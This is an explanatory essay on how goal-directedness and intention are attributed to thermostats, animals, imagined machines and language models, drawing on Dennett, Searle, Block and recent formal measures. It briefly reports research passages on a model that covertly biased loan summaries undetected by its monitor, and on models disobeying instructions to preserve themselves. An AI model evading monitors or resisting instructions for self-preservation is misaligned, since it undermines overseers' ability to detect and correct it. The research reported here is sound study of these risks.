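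McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he argued that ascribing beliefs can be useful even here. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and the three beliefs describe what these have in common. If someone cuts a thermostat's wires to the furnace, it can help a repairer to say that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold, since this places the fault beyond the thermostat.

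He also gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. Another controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The example shows that people can use the language of belief to reason about machines. But a plumber could have reasoned just as well from the design stance, by asking which sensors were giving wrong readings.

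McCarthy deals with stones and lecterns more neatly than Dennett does. He thinks a good ascription of beliefs should make the system's behaviour somewhat rational, with new beliefs coming from observation or following from old ones. Among ascriptions that account for the behaviour equally well, he prefers the one with the fewest beliefs. A stone does nothing that needs explaining, so the best ascription gives it no beliefs.

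McCarthy also proposed a test for deliberate action, which is closer to doing something on purpose. A machine's output is deliberate if different intentions would have changed it. Applying the test requires a theory in which intentions can change while other factors stay the same. McCarthy compares this with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. Because they share a theory of skiing, they can settle whether he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, without imagining a whole alternative world. McCarthy warns that a concept like deliberate action may seem to disappear if we look for it in a complete physical description instead.

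If a thermostat's dial setting counted as an intention, turning on the furnace would pass this test, because the furnace would have stayed off at a lower setting. McCarthy can avoid calling this deliberate, since he ascribes mental qualities one at a time and gives the thermostat only beliefs and a goal. But the test then works only if we have another way to tell which machines have intentions.

### Whether the patterns are real

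Critics have suspected that Dennett's view turns beliefs and desires into convenient fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers them by asking what makes any pattern real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and adding random errors, more in some pictures than in others. In the picture with the most errors, the bars are completely hidden.

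One can transmit any such picture by sending the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits (binary digits). If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions takes far fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so the list takes about 90. When too many dots are wrong, describing the bars doesn't shorten the message. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

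Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to connect dots on a grid with minds. Each cell in the grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet people have shown that one could build a computer out of these cells, and such a computer could play chess against itself.

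Anyone could predict this chess player perfectly from the rule alone, but they would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its move by working out the best move for White. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine, but the risk is small and they would avoid a vast amount of calculation. The chess-playing pattern is there in the grid for anyone to find, with nothing hidden, even though there is nothing about chess in the rule.

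Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real in the same way. He compares the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but one that nobody has got rich by betting on. He also holds that patterns of belief and desire have causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign leads people to believe predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does.

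Compression convincingly answers the charge of fiction by showing that a description captures something, but it doesn't show whether that something is wanting or only behaviour that looks like wanting. The bars are a real pattern too, and nobody thinks the dots want to form them. The philosopher James McAllister observes that empirical data contain many patterns, which raises the question of which ones tell us about the world.

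### What observers contribute

Real patterns can also conflict. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she will not. Each theory is right on some occasions when the other is wrong, and each man treats his own failures as noise. If both theories predict well over the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs, and then "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

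Dennett's claim is hard to accept about something as serious as Ella's intention to kill herself, since whether she has formed it does not seem to be up to Brown or Jones. But it is also easy to exaggerate, because people who say that intention "depends on the observer" may mean any of three things.

Those who say that intentionality depends on observers may mean that observers supply the evidence for it. We usually find out what an animal or another person is trying to do by watching and interpreting their behaviour. Doctors also diagnose many viral infections by interpreting symptoms, but whether the patient has the virus doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

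Saying that observers attribute agency to a system may mean that they choose how to describe it. The same person can treat a chess computer as a rational opponent while playing it and as a set of circuits while repairing it, and both descriptions can be correct. But choosing a description does not make it work. As Dennett says, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas.

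Or they may mean that observers make the description true, so that a system would have no goals if nobody saw it as having any. This is a much stronger claim. Dennett rejects it when he says that the success of the intentional stance is objective, though his wording in 1971 came closer to it. His remarks about Ella require only that observers may sometimes choose between equally good descriptions. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote in 1943 that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but they did not make clear which of the three claims they meant.

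### Goals as projections

Ernest Nagel spent much of his career looking for an objective account of goal-directedness. Yet in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he called it "at least an open question" whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. He thought people might often classify the same system differently, depending on their perspective and prior assumptions. His evidence was again the pre-Newtonian view of falling bodies.

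This evidence is weak, because the earlier physicists may have been wrong. Suppes reports a more interesting argument from Nagel, that physicists can state the laws of mechanics as "extremal principles", which describe a moving body as taking the path that makes a certain quantity as small as possible (or, in some cases, as large). These principles sound goal-directed, yet they give the same predictions as the usual laws of force. The example shows that physicists can choose between descriptions, but not that observers make one of them true. Nagel went on to defend his system-property view.

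Okasha goes further and gives three reasons to suspect that people project goals onto nature. The first is that biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", except in neuroscience and psychology, whereas they talk about functions all the time. He admits this is not decisive, since people can attribute goals without using the word.

His next reason is that the supposedly goal-directed processes have little in common. They include a tadpole growing into a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb, a salmon finding its home stream, a person writing an article and an engine running. Each reliably reaches some endpoint, but understanding how one works doesn't help us understand how the others do.

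The last reason is people's tendency to see purpose where there is none, which Okasha thinks could affect scientists and philosophers too. The processes may be united only by how they strike us, as similar to the conscious pursuit of a goal or to the work of someone who had a goal in mind. This places the similarity in our reaction, whereas Woodfield places it in the processes themselves, which he thinks come from inner states resembling wants.

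Okasha treats this only as a serious possibility, since inner representations of goals might still turn out to unite these processes. His arguments also leave room for a middle position, in which a salmon and a writer could both really have goals even if nothing interesting unites everything that people call goal-directed. Cyanide and snake venom, for example, are both really poisonous, though they kill in quite different ways. Nor does a tendency to see too many purposes show that there are none, since people who see faces in clouds also see the real faces of their friends.

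The ethologist David McFarland took the most extreme position. As Okasha recounts, he thought that not even human behaviour is goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that it is. This is difficult to state consistently, because a delusion is itself a false belief about something. The view that goals and beliefs are projected has a similar problem. If they exist only where an observer sees them, then the observer's own beliefs need another observer, and so on without end. Dennett makes the related point that the Martians might fail to see us as intentional systems, but could not make and communicate predictions without seeing themselves as such.

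### Whether goals depend on human interest

Bedau considers the view that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. This would exclude most marbles and pendulums, because nobody cares where they come to rest. He gives three arguments against it:

- Goal-directed systems could not have existed without human beings.
- People take no interest in most of the goals that things have. There are surely living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals too.
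- Someone can take an interest in a system without giving it a goal. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not make the marble goal-directed.

These arguments are effective against the view that observers' interest creates goals. They do not affect the claims that observers supply the evidence or choose the description. They also do not affect Dennett's criterion, because a dinosaur's behaviour was predictable from the intentional stance even though nobody was there to adopt it.

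A projectivist could also adjust the view to avoid them. On some theories of colour, a tomato that nobody ever sees is red because it *would* look red to people like us. In the same way, an undiscovered animal could have goals because it would strike us as pursuing them. Caring about a marble would not give it goals, because it would still not strike us as trying to get anywhere.

On this version, it is difficult to decide whose reactions count. A falling stone might have seemed to a physicist before Newton to be heading for its natural place, but it does not seem that way to a modern one. If only well-informed observers count, we have to say what they need to know. Presumably they need to know facts about the stone, such as whether it can get round obstacles. Those facts, rather than the observers' reactions, then seem to determine whether the stone's behaviour is intentional.

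Bedau's theory doesn't completely exclude projection either. He thinks goal-directed behaviour must be good for something. He quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who held that observers project value onto nature and that without consciousness there would be no good or evil. Bedau accepts that if Callicott were right about value, goals might be projections too. But he thinks claims about what is "good for" something are less controversial than claims about justice or moral rightness, because we can find out by investigation whether water makes a plant healthier.

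### Real and as-if mental states

John Searle objects that a system can behave as if it had a mind without having one. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he holds that consciousness and "intrinsic intentionality" are biological features of the physical world. Jafarov's dissertation on Searle (2019) describes how Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from two other things that people call intentionality. Someone's belief that the room is cold is intrinsically about the room's temperature. The number 20 on a thermostat's dial has only derived intentionality, because people use it to stand for a temperature. An electrician who told Dennett that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" was speaking as if the lightning had a desire, although it has none.

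On this view, observers make the dial stand for 20 degrees, but they don't determine what a person believes. It also implies that the governor doesn't really want a steady speed, just as the lightning doesn't really want anything, even if treating the governor as having that desire predicts the engine's behaviour well. This fits ordinary judgements better than Dennett's view does. A hungry person wants food whether or not crediting her with that desire would help anyone predict her behaviour.

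Dennett thinks trying to separate real believers from as-if ones would either go on for ever or end in an arbitrary decision. He illustrates this with a gradually improved thermostat, where no single addition seems to turn as-if beliefs into real ones. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) also calls Searle's account of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic", because it gives consciousness a subjective kind of existence that science must accept alongside the objective things it studies.

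The improved thermostat does not prove that there is no difference between having intentions and only seeming to have them. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, because most biological attributes come in degrees. But he adds that there can still be clear cases on either side, such as the *Portia* spider's unplanned detours. He also notes that if something behaved in every respect as if it had intentions, no experiment on its behaviour could show whether it really had them. Searle can accept this, since it concerns how we could tell whether something has intentions, not what makes it have them.

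### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do, and in everything they would do in other circumstances, even though only one of them behaves intelligently. The difference would lie in how they process information.

His example is an imaginary machine that can hold an hour's conversation. People have gone through every possible conversation of that length and stored in the machine all those in which one speaker's replies sound like an ordinary person's. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and prints the next reply. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour very well, since it always gives a sensible answer. But the machine seems no more intelligent than a jukebox, and whatever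 intelligence its replies show is that of the people who chose the conversations.

One reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns. The conversation could then take 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, courses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argues that as we ask a system to cope with more kinds of situation, the complexity of a simple design grows explosively. A brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must use a far more efficient method. If something the size of a brain can talk sensibly about anything, we can be confident that it isn't looking up its answers.

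This explains why behaviour is such good evidence of intelligence in practice, but it does not answer Block's point about what intelligence consists in. If the machine would be unintelligent, intelligence depends on something besides behaviour, even if no such machine could exist. Dennett could accept that the machine would have beliefs, as his criterion seems to imply. Alternatively, he could add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour, but he would then give up the claim that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer.

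The machine is an even less plausible example of acting on purpose. Suppose it prints that it is going to change the subject, and then does so in its next reply. A person who did this would have formed an intention and carried it out, but both of the machine's replies come from a conversation that someone else selected. If a copying error had replaced the second reply with more on the old subject, the machine would have printed that, and nothing in it would have detected the mistake.

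## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett counts a system as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably, but he does not say how reliable the predictions must be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns a version of his idea into a numerical measure. It compares predictions that assume the system pursues a stated goal but makes some mistakes with predictions that assume it chooses at random. The more the goal-based predictions improve on the random ones, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that goal.

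### A mouse and some cheese

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of squares, and on each trial there is cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and turns left or right. If it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, an observer who assumes that it turns at random still gives each turn a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese must also assume an error rate. The measure uses the rate that gives the best predictions, which here is 10%, so this observer gives a turn towards the cheese a probability of 0.9.

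Each prediction then earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The mouse's score is the average difference between the two observers. With logarithms to base 2, this is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits per choice.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0. Dennett measured his pictures of black and white bars in the same units. Someone who knows where the cheese was, and assumes that the mouse was after it, can record a long series of turns by the mouse in the first example using 0.53 fewer bits per turn.

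A system can be perfectly predictable and still score 0. A mouse that always turns left, for example, finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese predicts its turns no better than chance.

The error rate has to be adjustable because otherwise the score would depend on arbitrary units. Suppose an observer uses a standard, fixed formula to turn the value of the cheese into a probability that the mouse will go for it. If finding the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1, the formula gives 88%. If the same outcomes count as +2 and −2, it gives 98%. A mouse that always found the cheese would then seem more goal-directed in the second case, though nothing about the mouse had changed.

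An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a range of goals for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on simulated agents that had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, the agents' score for reaching it fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the region. A narrower goal therefore described them better than the one the researchers had optimised them for.

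### What a thermostat scores

We can apply the measure to a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly brings the room to 18 or 22 degrees, with equal probability, and the thermostat then turns the furnace on or off. A choice succeeds if it lets the temperature move towards 20. A working thermostat always succeeds, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. It does better than the mouse that makes mistakes, and probably better than a person who works a heater by hand and sometimes forgets.

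The high score shows that the thermostat's success is not due to chance. A switch stuck in the "on" position succeeds half the time but scores 0. The score does not show how much the thermostat wants a warm room, or whether it wants one at all. If it did, the thermostat's higher score would mean that it wants warmth more than the mouse wants cheese.

The score also doesn't show that we need to mention a goal to predict what the thermostat will do, because it compares the goal only with chance. The rule "the contact closes when the strip is cold" predicts the furnace just as well. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and two colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, between the hypotheses that a system is an agent with a goal and that it is just a device. This is closer to Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance, which was that the alternatives are often impractical.

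The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. If an electrician mistakenly wires the thermostat backwards, it will heat warm rooms and leave cold ones cold. It still scores 1 bit, because "it always avoids 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues explain how to make such scores negative, but they leave out the sign for simplicity. They add that the unsigned score fits the idea of measuring how likely it is that a result is an accident. That is different from measuring whether anything aims at the result, since the miswired thermostat moves the room away from 20 degrees every time although nobody intended it to.

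The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If a system's own output can count as its goal, any system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score. The stuck switch, for instance, would count as perfectly directed at keeping the furnace on. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals in terms of outcomes beyond the system's own actions. They treat the score as evidence from a particular set of outcomes, so a low score may only mean that nobody considered the right outcome.

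They also prove that, in one special case, the measure never gives a system a higher score for pursuing an end than for pursuing the means to it. Suppose that the cheese is always in the right-hand square, so the mouse's final position determines whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then scores at least as highly for being in a certain square as for getting cheese, and we cannot tell from the score alone which of the two it is after. When the cheese changes sides, as in the original example, the two scores can differ, because a mouse that wants cheese has to be in different squares on different trials.

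### Whether the system would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe to argue that we should look beyond what a system actually does. The rock stops the water as well as any rock could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

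They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. When the mouse heads in one direction, it moves that way 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while heading left gives only 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left becomes the better choice, with a probability of 0.7. If the mouse has enough trials to discover this and starts heading left, it counts as an agent. A single change after the mouse had settled into its habits would not be a fair test.

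On its own, a thermostat fails this test. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known the heater would work this way, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say much the same about AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system will not usually adapt.

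A simple device can owe its apparent goal to how someone designed it, but counting the designer as part of the system makes the test too easy to pass. A plumber who chooses a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would also count as an agent. The plumber and the designer each pass the test without the rock or the thermostat. A controller that learns which way to move its valve passes by itself, although the steady speed that results may matter only to its owner.

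Tests of this kind can reveal differences that the predictive measure misses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. "It wants to get into the garden" predicts the whining equally well in both cases. We could test which is true by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner plainly doesn't believe it. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned response.

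Researchers trained an AI model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the applicants it disfavoured more critically, which the monitor did not detect. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see what it does.

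### Missing cheese and competing mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments modify the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and searching for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any behaviour is optimal for getting something the system cannot affect.

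MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, which does not look permissive. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out in a note that 0 is the highest score available in this situation, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. A bigger problem is that the measure fails to detect when a mouse really is searching. Definitions based on persistence had the same problem with goals that do not exist. We could put some cheese back and see what the mouse does, but we would then be measuring its behaviour in a different situation.

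In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They say that whether the mouse counts as directed at the black hole depends on how we model the situation. If we model the mouse as making a choice that does not affect the outcome, it scores 0. This seems the right result for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's turns are no evidence of whether it wants to end up in a black hole.

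Their objection about how finely one specifies a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. When there is only one piece of cheese in the grid, all of these goals predict the same turns and get the same score. Experimenters can separate some of them, for example by offering cream cheese or bread, but a more detailed description of the goal is always possible. So there may be no single correct description of what the mouse wants. There can still be a fact about whether it is after food, just as a map can correctly place a town in France without showing its streets.

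Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. If both want the cheese and only one can have it, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use don't allow influence to run in a circle, so they cannot represent this mutual dependence directly. Game theory offers ways to break the circle, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation of the method, especially since people and AI systems usually act among others. But it only limits what observers can calculate, and a mouse can still want the cheese when a rival makes its behaviour harder to analyse.

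### Many readings of the same behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that one system can have many interpretations. They describe a system only by its behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs. An interpretation consists of an imagined world and an event that counts as success in it. The imagined world represents what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. An interpretation is permissible if, in that world, no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once.

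Every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be a trivial one. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is always an interpretation on which that behaviour is the only best one. This interpretation has the system believe that success becomes impossible as soon as it does anything other than what it actually does. It would have a thermostat believe that it can succeed only by turning on the furnace in the cold, and a lectern believe that it can succeed only by staying still.

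McGregor and colleagues regard this as a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. In the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether tests like Orseau's could distinguish agents from other systems even in principle.

The theorem shows that every system has some interpretation as an agent, but not that all such interpretations are equally good. It is less damaging than it sounds, because it relies on allowing any imagined world, however strange. Requiring the observer to use the system's real surroundings and a goal that lies outside the system's own actions rules out most of these interpretations. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the strange ones would ever help to explain anything, but their framework does not yet provide a way to rank interpretations.

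Their framework also implies that an agent can act as if it believes something it thinks is unlikely. Suppose that an agent's first action succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the agent enters one room, where button A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent enters another room, where only button B works. The agent needs only one success and cannot tell which room it is in, so it should press B, which makes success certain. Pressing A would leave the probability at 0.9. An observer who sees the agent press B might conclude that it believes its first action failed, even if it thinks failure unlikely and presses B because its choice matters only if that action failed.

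In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether a system has agency depends on choices the observer has to make first, which they call a reference frame. They take agency to require four things: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the reference frame.

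A system's boundary depends on what we count as part of the system. For example, someone using a stick to feel their way can count the stick as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings. Whether an action originates in a system depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so, and a rock could count as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of usefulness. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change, because a thermostat's output changes with the temperature while the rule it follows stays the same.

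This explains why the thermostat could pass one test and fail another. It scores 1 bit because its output depends on the temperature, and it fails the test in *Discovering Agents* because its rule is fixed. These results are consistent because the tests measure different things. But Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They also say that researchers should compare principles for choosing frames, which would be pointless if no frame were better than another. And each frame has a correct answer, just as a passenger's speed has a correct value whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground.

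### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how these systems choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends talk of goals on Dennett's grounds. An observer who works out a model's goal from the first half of a task can predict the second half much more easily. The researchers make no claim about the model's mental states, and they admit that it is often difficult to establish whether a model did something intentionally.

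A model may perform poorly because it lacks ability, even if it is pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how fully models use their abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 18, and it reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

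Most of the models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Urging a model to make an effort helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A low score may then reflect a conflict between goals rather than a weak goal.

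In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small OpenAI model to find its way through grids with walls. Its moves were no less accurate when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who scored only its success at reaching the goal, which was 98.9%, would not have noticed that the key affected its moves.

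Consistent errors can be evidence of a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into a consistent part, like arrows that all land to the left of a target, and an inconsistent part, like arrows that land all around it. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the inconsistent share became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The inconsistency counts against explaining most of those errors by a hidden goal. Even consistent errors would not establish one, since a false belief can also produce the same wrong answer every time.

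*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would disobey instructions in order to do things that are useful for many different goals, such as preserving themselves. This was rare, but most of the models did it at least once. Two models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9%. The behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the situation, which makes it hard to attribute to a drive that all such systems share.

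A preference that predicts behaviour in one setting may not predict it in others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

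The models could have done better, since their work won 77% of comparisons when the researchers simply urged them to try hard. They also responded to some consequences, as their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. By contrast, a rat that presses a lever to get food presses it less when the food loses its appeal. The result does not show that the models have no preferences, because a person might also write equally good essays for two charities while preferring one. But it does show that a ranking can predict one kind of choice very well without motivating other behaviour.

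### Looking for goals inside a model

Since different goals can predict the same behaviour, some researchers look for goals in a model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, so there may be no common internal sign of that goal. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it wants something yellow.

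They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained other networks as detectors, to identify each network's task from the numbers inside it. The detectors did no better than chance. However, sorting points is very different from seeking cheese, and the failure of these detectors doesn't show that all others would fail.

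Arghal and colleagues had more success by examining their model's internal activity. They trained a detector to reconstruct the grid from that activity. It identified about 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal with a faulty picture of where things were.

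This is the kind of evidence that behaviour alone cannot provide, but it is not conclusive. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the reconstructed one. More importantly, a detector may find information that the model does not use. On Bechtel's account, such information would not represent anything. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers at the points where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at certain other points.

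Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model in a grid with a key and a door. They inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each position, and used these values to predict further moves. Before the model reasoned about a move, the predictions were right 29% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. After it reasoned, they were right 45% of the time. Reasoning also brought its moves closer to what its apparent beliefs and values recommended, but it sometimes walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the wall blocked its way.

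Okcu and colleagues also moved passages of reasoning from one decision to another, and the model's choice followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing its internal activity had much less effect. If an intention is a state that controls what a system does, the reasoning is a better candidate than the decoded map. But the model usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. When it explicitly announced a decision, it had almost always settled on the move already, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier, so the announcement can't have fixed the choice in those cases.

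## How people decide that something was done on purpose

People can usually tell within seconds whether a stranger dropped a glass or threw it, and they seldom calculate how well a goal predicts the behaviour. Psychologists have studied these everyday judgements since the 1940s, first by showing people moving shapes and later by asking them when they would use the word "intentionally". Their results help to explain why people deny that a governor acts on purpose, but not whether people are right to deny it.

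### Triangles that chase and hide

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others all described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room. She escapes with one of them, and the other smashes the walls in a rage.

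Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to interpret the shapes' movements as the actions of people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. The women had been told to see the shapes as people, but nobody had told them which motives to see.

A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

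In Heider and Simmel's film, when a triangle and the door moved together, everyone saw the triangle moving the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the door moves only when something is touching it, while the triangles and the disc also move by themselves. They predicted that viewers would see the door pushing the triangle if the door had moved alone elsewhere in the film and the triangle had not, but they did not test this. When one figure runs into another and the other then moves off, viewers take the one that moved first to have hit the other. So if a scene of the large triangle hitting the small one is played in reverse, the small one appears to hit the large one.

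If this explanation is right, a governor should look more like the door than like the triangles. Its balls rise only when the spindle turns faster, and its valve moves only when the linkage pushes it. A homing torpedo, which seems to move by itself, should look more like a triangle.

Viewers also relied on what else was happening. A disc that enters a rectangle might be hiding, looking for something or responding to an invitation. Most viewers said it was hiding, presumably because the triangles were fighting at the time. Heider and Simmel compared this with seeing two animals run through long grass. If a dog is behind a rabbit, we see the dog chasing the rabbit, but if a small rabbit is behind a big one, we see the small one following. What we already know about dogs and rabbits therefore affects which goals we see.

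### What infants expect of a jumping circle

Adults have seen a lot of stories and cartoons, which might explain why they find characters in moving shapes. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra therefore studied infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes a version of the experiment in which a small circle repeatedly jumps over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then take the rectangle away. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer if the small circle kept jumping than if it went straight to the large one. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review several such experiments, with infants aged 6 to 12 months.

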